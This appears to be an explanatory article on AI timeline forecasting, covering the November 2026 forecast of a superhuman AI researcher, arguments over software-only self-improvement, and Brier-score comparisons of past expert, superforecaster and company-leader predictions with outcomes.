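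As another check, the team compared events with the 2025 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, which the team later raised to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's measured help to researchers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied there that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. That is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't answer the objection about research.

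### The forecast of 10 November 2026

The forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

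They used several methods, some of which appear below.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

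Only the full model allows for further acceleration from automation. Its date becomes later if the runs must also match a more modest 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which rules out many of the most explosive runs. The methods also draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from inside a single company.

The full model had not predicted the speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the runs had reached 1.7-fold by November, so the February date rests on runs that had looked very unusual three months earlier. A surprise like this could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Suppose a speed-up of that size had a 4% chance beforehand, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is real is then

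(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

Someone who initially trusted the model less would get a higher figure, and Lifland and his colleagues think the model had been too slow. But they rely heavily on an estimate with wide margins of error. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers were unsure how to combine them.

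A company would reach the superhuman AI researcher milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI researchers. This milestone is different from AGI, because the system might still be poor at treating a patient or running a newspaper. The forecast that general AI would follow soon afterwards is separate and depends on the feedback. Lifland and his colleagues gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas LEAP's median date for AGI was 2050.

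Both dates in the November forecast also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. The forecasters themselves called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not ready to make such a researcher safe. If governments or companies took that advice, the milestone could come years later, and the delay would not show that the model was wrong.

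### Too few measurements of long tasks

An automated coder would have to complete projects that take people months, and almost nobody has measured AI on tasks that long. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that time horizons longer than about a month at 80% success would mean little, and doubted that good tests of such long tasks would exist. Kokotajlo feared that, because longer tasks cost more to build and to time, METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when forecasters needed to know whether the curve was bending upwards. METR did publish new results in November 2026, though Kinniment and colleagues reported that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

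The switch to coding uplift avoids the question of what a one-year task would look like, but it makes the forecast depend on programmers' impressions of their own speed, which have been unreliable. METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because it also used test results, but Lorica notes that much of the study covered tasks with clear answers, so its findings may not apply to more complex work.

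### Whether better software is enough

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the feedback itself. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said their main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems use a fixed stock of chips and data so much more efficiently that they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not before 2029. Erdil put the probability at 10 to 20% over the next three years. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

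Erdil's two figures are consistent because, if software alone is not enough, AI can still keep improving as companies build more data centres and collect more data, though that takes years. Much of the gap between late 2027 and 2040 therefore comes from disagreement about how strongly a limit on experiments slows AI research, which no one has yet observed. The AI Futures Project's model already includes such a limit.

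METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the pilot study, cited in the Safety Report, on whether AI progress would triple in pace. Experts and superforecasters initially gave very different forecasts, but they nearly agreed once they assumed that AI would outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects. Excellent results on day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected them. The study had only eight experts and ten superforecasters, so its figures are not robust, but they suggest that month-long research projects are the more useful test to watch.

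### Research that a computer cannot check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes an experiment in which leading AI agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones, and they point out that most tests of self-improvement use easily verified tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of self-improvement seriously, but they object to the evidence behind forecasts of a fast transition.

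Three days later Patel announced that he had changed his mind in the opposite direction. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. AI's very rapid progress in mathematics, where one system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, strongly influenced him. So did Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

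Patel concedes that AI has mostly solved problems people had posed and has rarely produced important new questions. He argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants a method that works, and a persistent search through combinations of known ideas may find one. He cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier because most of its components already existed.

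The machine-learning researcher Cindy Wu replied that progress depends on someone choosing a good measure, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure AI can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that general measures exist, including how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that researchers develop for one such measure also tend to help elsewhere. For example, the transformer began as a way to translate, and reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs.

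The history supports Patel on this last point, but Wu's objection is still reasonable. Wu had in mind the skill of designing useful evaluations, and the models failed at this in METR's November tests. A system could therefore become extremely good at improving a score that people had chosen, but still need people to notice when the score stopped mattering. Such a system would greatly speed up research without being a superhuman AI researcher.

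People can therefore agree on how fast test scores will rise and still differ by years on when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, which Erdil co-founded. Kapoor and his colleagues add a delay between a capable system and its effects on society. For example, AI may soon find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. The AI Futures Project's dates are for what AI can do inside a company, so they are little help in predicting when a hospital will benefit.

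Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year to bring AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

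## How earlier forecasts compare with events

In about a year, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's expectations for 2027 will be easy to compare with events. Many older forecasts about AI were for dates that have already passed, and their accuracy offers some evidence about whose judgement to trust.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)² over all the forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

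In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and a group of experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 for the experts, both very poor on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. An event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 tries, so a single bad score doesn't prove poor judgement, and the score becomes informative only over many questions.

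A forecaster's score depends partly on how hard the questions are. Someone who forecasts whether it will rain in the Sahara will score well without much skill. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, but the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems now answer different ones. Its organisers adjust the scores for difficulty, though Good Judgment points out that each adjustment adds uncertainty.

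A forecast that doesn't define AGI has no clear outcome to score. If someone gives AGI a 70% chance by 2027 and two honest judges disagree about whether it has arrived, the squared-error penalty is 0.09 according to one and 0.49 according to the other. A forecast without a deadline can never be scored as wrong, because the event might still happen. Even an eccentric definition is better than none, because it makes the forecast checkable. *2025 in AI predictions*, for example, marks as false a prediction that a company called HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. The forecaster had defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as the forecaster could, which few people would accept as general intelligence.

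### The 2022 tournament

The two groups in the Olympiad example took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers.

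Four of those answers were about the abilities of AI systems. The table gives the probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
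| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, where lower is better. Both groups would have done far better by giving every question a 50% chance. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but the four results are close to being a single result, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all of them. Anyone more optimistic about language models would have forecast every row more accurately.

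Over all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because experts did worse on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and again the experts were further off. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology as well as AI, but only their AI forecasts were more accurate as a result.

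Individual forecasters of both kinds easily beat educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers made the forecasts much more accurate, but still no more accurate than the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules, so the result doesn't mean that extending a trend will always beat an expert.

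The correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 was close to zero for every risk. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-term views deserved more weight, although the organisers had also hoped it would.

### Todd's comparison over 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

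| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
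| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than those of most experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so most of them missed by even more.

More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the survey in the last row, and their median date was 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had assumed a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the result.

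Todd reviewed the numbers in an article he had published in March 2025 and the forecasts he had made as a member of the LEAP panel since August of that year. He compared each with the outcome and with other people's forecasts. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside the range he had given. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

This is a reasonable way to look for bias, but the questions aren't a representative sample of forecasts about AI. Todd chose them partly because he had answered them, and the mathematics question gets attention because its answer was surprising. He had also argued in the March article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. He therefore had some stake in showing that the hype had been nearly right, although he is candid about his own errors.

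Timing is also a problem, because Todd scored several end-of-2026 forecasts in October. If a benchmark score had already passed the prediction, the forecast was clearly too low, but if it hadn't, the forecast still had two months to come true. An early count will therefore include more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. This can't explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could tilt the overall tally.

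Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score than those of survey panels because they are loosely worded. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* calls this false and rejects lines of code as a relevant measure. Redwood Research charitably took Amodei to mean only Anthropic's code, and noted that the prediction looks substantially worse if it covered all professional programming. In July 2026, 16 months after Amodei spoke, the UN scientific panel cited an estimate of 75% for AI developers. On Redwood's reading, Amodei was right about the direction but at least ten months too early, which fits Todd's description fairly well.

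### Forecasts that were about right

In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing school essays and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their predictions after the release of ChatGPT and judged the group's expectations "just right" overall. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that language models nonetheless surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both findings can be true because language models did little to bring many of the milestones closer.

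The forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed were accurate on most benchmarks. The 421 forecasters came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, METR's test of research tasks, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults.

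The participants were much more optimistic about AI than the typical expert, so their success suggests that the fast trend was visible to anyone who took it seriously. Todd gives a similar explanation for his early errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%. At low scores, progress tends to multiply the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%.

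### LEAP's forecast for the time horizon

When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Respondents predicted what the longest would be by the end of the year, and Forecasting Research reports medians of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos. That exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

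The experts' answer of 3.4 hours was consistent with METR's average since 2019. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 255 days, the horizon had to double about every seven months, which matches that average. For models since 2023, METR put the doubling time at 131 days, and at that rate the horizon would reach 5.8 hours by the end of December. Todd forecast six hours, and in late October he thought his forecast was on track.

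In METR's November results, the newest models had a time horizon of about one working week, presumably at 50% success. In April, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is now about five hours. This estimate is rough because METR has changed its tasks and the ratio differs between models, but five hours would be well above all three medians.

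The panel's longer-term forecast looks even more cautious. Experts expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours, a horizon that doubled every seven months, the long-run average, would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median expert therefore expected progress to fall below even that average rate soon after 2026. That slowdown had not begun by November, though shortages of money or chips could still cause it.

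### "AGI 2027"

Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report has made predictions for the following year since 2018 and then graded them in public. Each prediction needs a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody edits the wording afterwards. Of 69 graded predictions, the State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses.

The predictions carry no probabilities, so a hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret. If Benaich's team had given each one a probability of 100%, its Brier score would be 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. But the team deliberately picks events that would be surprising, and it could easily raise its hit rate by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

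Its members also grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to bear this in mind. They counted a 2020 prediction that someone would build the first model with ten trillion parameters as a hit because Microsoft demonstrated that it could train models with up to 32 trillion, though this was arguably a test of software and not a finished model. They graded other predictions more strictly. For 2026 the team had predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, and that spending on advertising for such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start to buy things, but both figures fell short, so the team counted the prediction as a miss. Lee considers it the most useful of the year's predictions because the threshold showed that the change was real but still small.

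Many of the missed predictions came true later than forecast. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this did not happen until 2022.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine new forecasts. Eight describe events, such as a cyberattack that steals the complete weights (the numerical parameters) of a closed model from a leading AI company. The ninth is "AGI 2027", with no definition, threshold or probability. Its deadline is also unclear, because the team usually grades its forecasts in October, before the year ends. Lee reports that the website's only explanation is that AI is progressing very fast.

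In his launch essay for *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) writes that sustained and fully autonomous self-improvement has not yet been demonstrated, which makes the AGI prediction more puzzling. Either he expects such self-improvement within about a year or he doesn't think AGI requires it, and without a definition of AGI, readers can't tell which. Two of the other eight forecasts would reveal more about general AI. One is that a team of AI agents, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on new models with equal time and computing power. The other is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. Both need careful measurement, but researchers could show that either was wrong.

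### From benchmark errors to dates for general AI

If forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, their dates for AGI may also be too late. Many people base their dates on the current rate of progress, so those who thought the time horizon doubled every seven months, when it was doubling every four or five, should move their dates earlier. Most of the errors in 2025 and 2026 were also underestimates, on tests as different as mathematics and programming. Forecasters underestimated revenue too. Even those who got benchmarks right for 2025 expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

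Revenue is important evidence that AI has become good at more than tests, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores.

The objection is that benchmarks and the wider economy move at different speeds. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. At that point, AI was assisting with fewer than 6% of work tasks, though this was more than people had expected.

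The absence of an effect on GDP is weaker evidence that general AI is far off than it looks. Annualised AI revenue of $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world economy. Even if it tripled every year, it would be under 3% after three years, so the economy could look normal until shortly before it changed a great deal. Most definitions of general AI also concern what a system can do, not how many companies have bought it. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect the effects of general AI to lag behind its arrival, but not to expect it to arrive later.

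A stronger version of the objection is that progress has been narrow. Developers had hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would also make models better at work that is harder to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, it became clear during 2025 that this was mostly not happening. Nearly all the public benchmarks that forecasters got most wrong have answers that a computer can mark. LEAP's date, by contrast, depends on the office profession where AI progress is slowest, so faster progress in programming does not directly bring it forward.

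Better AI programming may indirectly help AI match psychotherapists sooner, because programming is part of AI research. It will help if researchers find ways to train models on work without clear answers. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes this indirect effect more plausible than it was in spring 2026. If the obstacle is instead that nobody can tell for years whether a course of therapy worked, faster programming will help much less.

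The record of earlier forecasts is a good reason to forecast earlier dates for automated programming and for AI that speeds up its own development. It supports a smaller and less certain change to dates for AI that can do every kind of office work. It gives little reason to adopt the dates of whoever scored best recently, because in the survey for 2025, respondents who expected general AI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late.

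The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and should test the economic forecasts better, since they include labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The superforecasters can expect a better Brier score than the experts on this question only if the true chance was below 5%.
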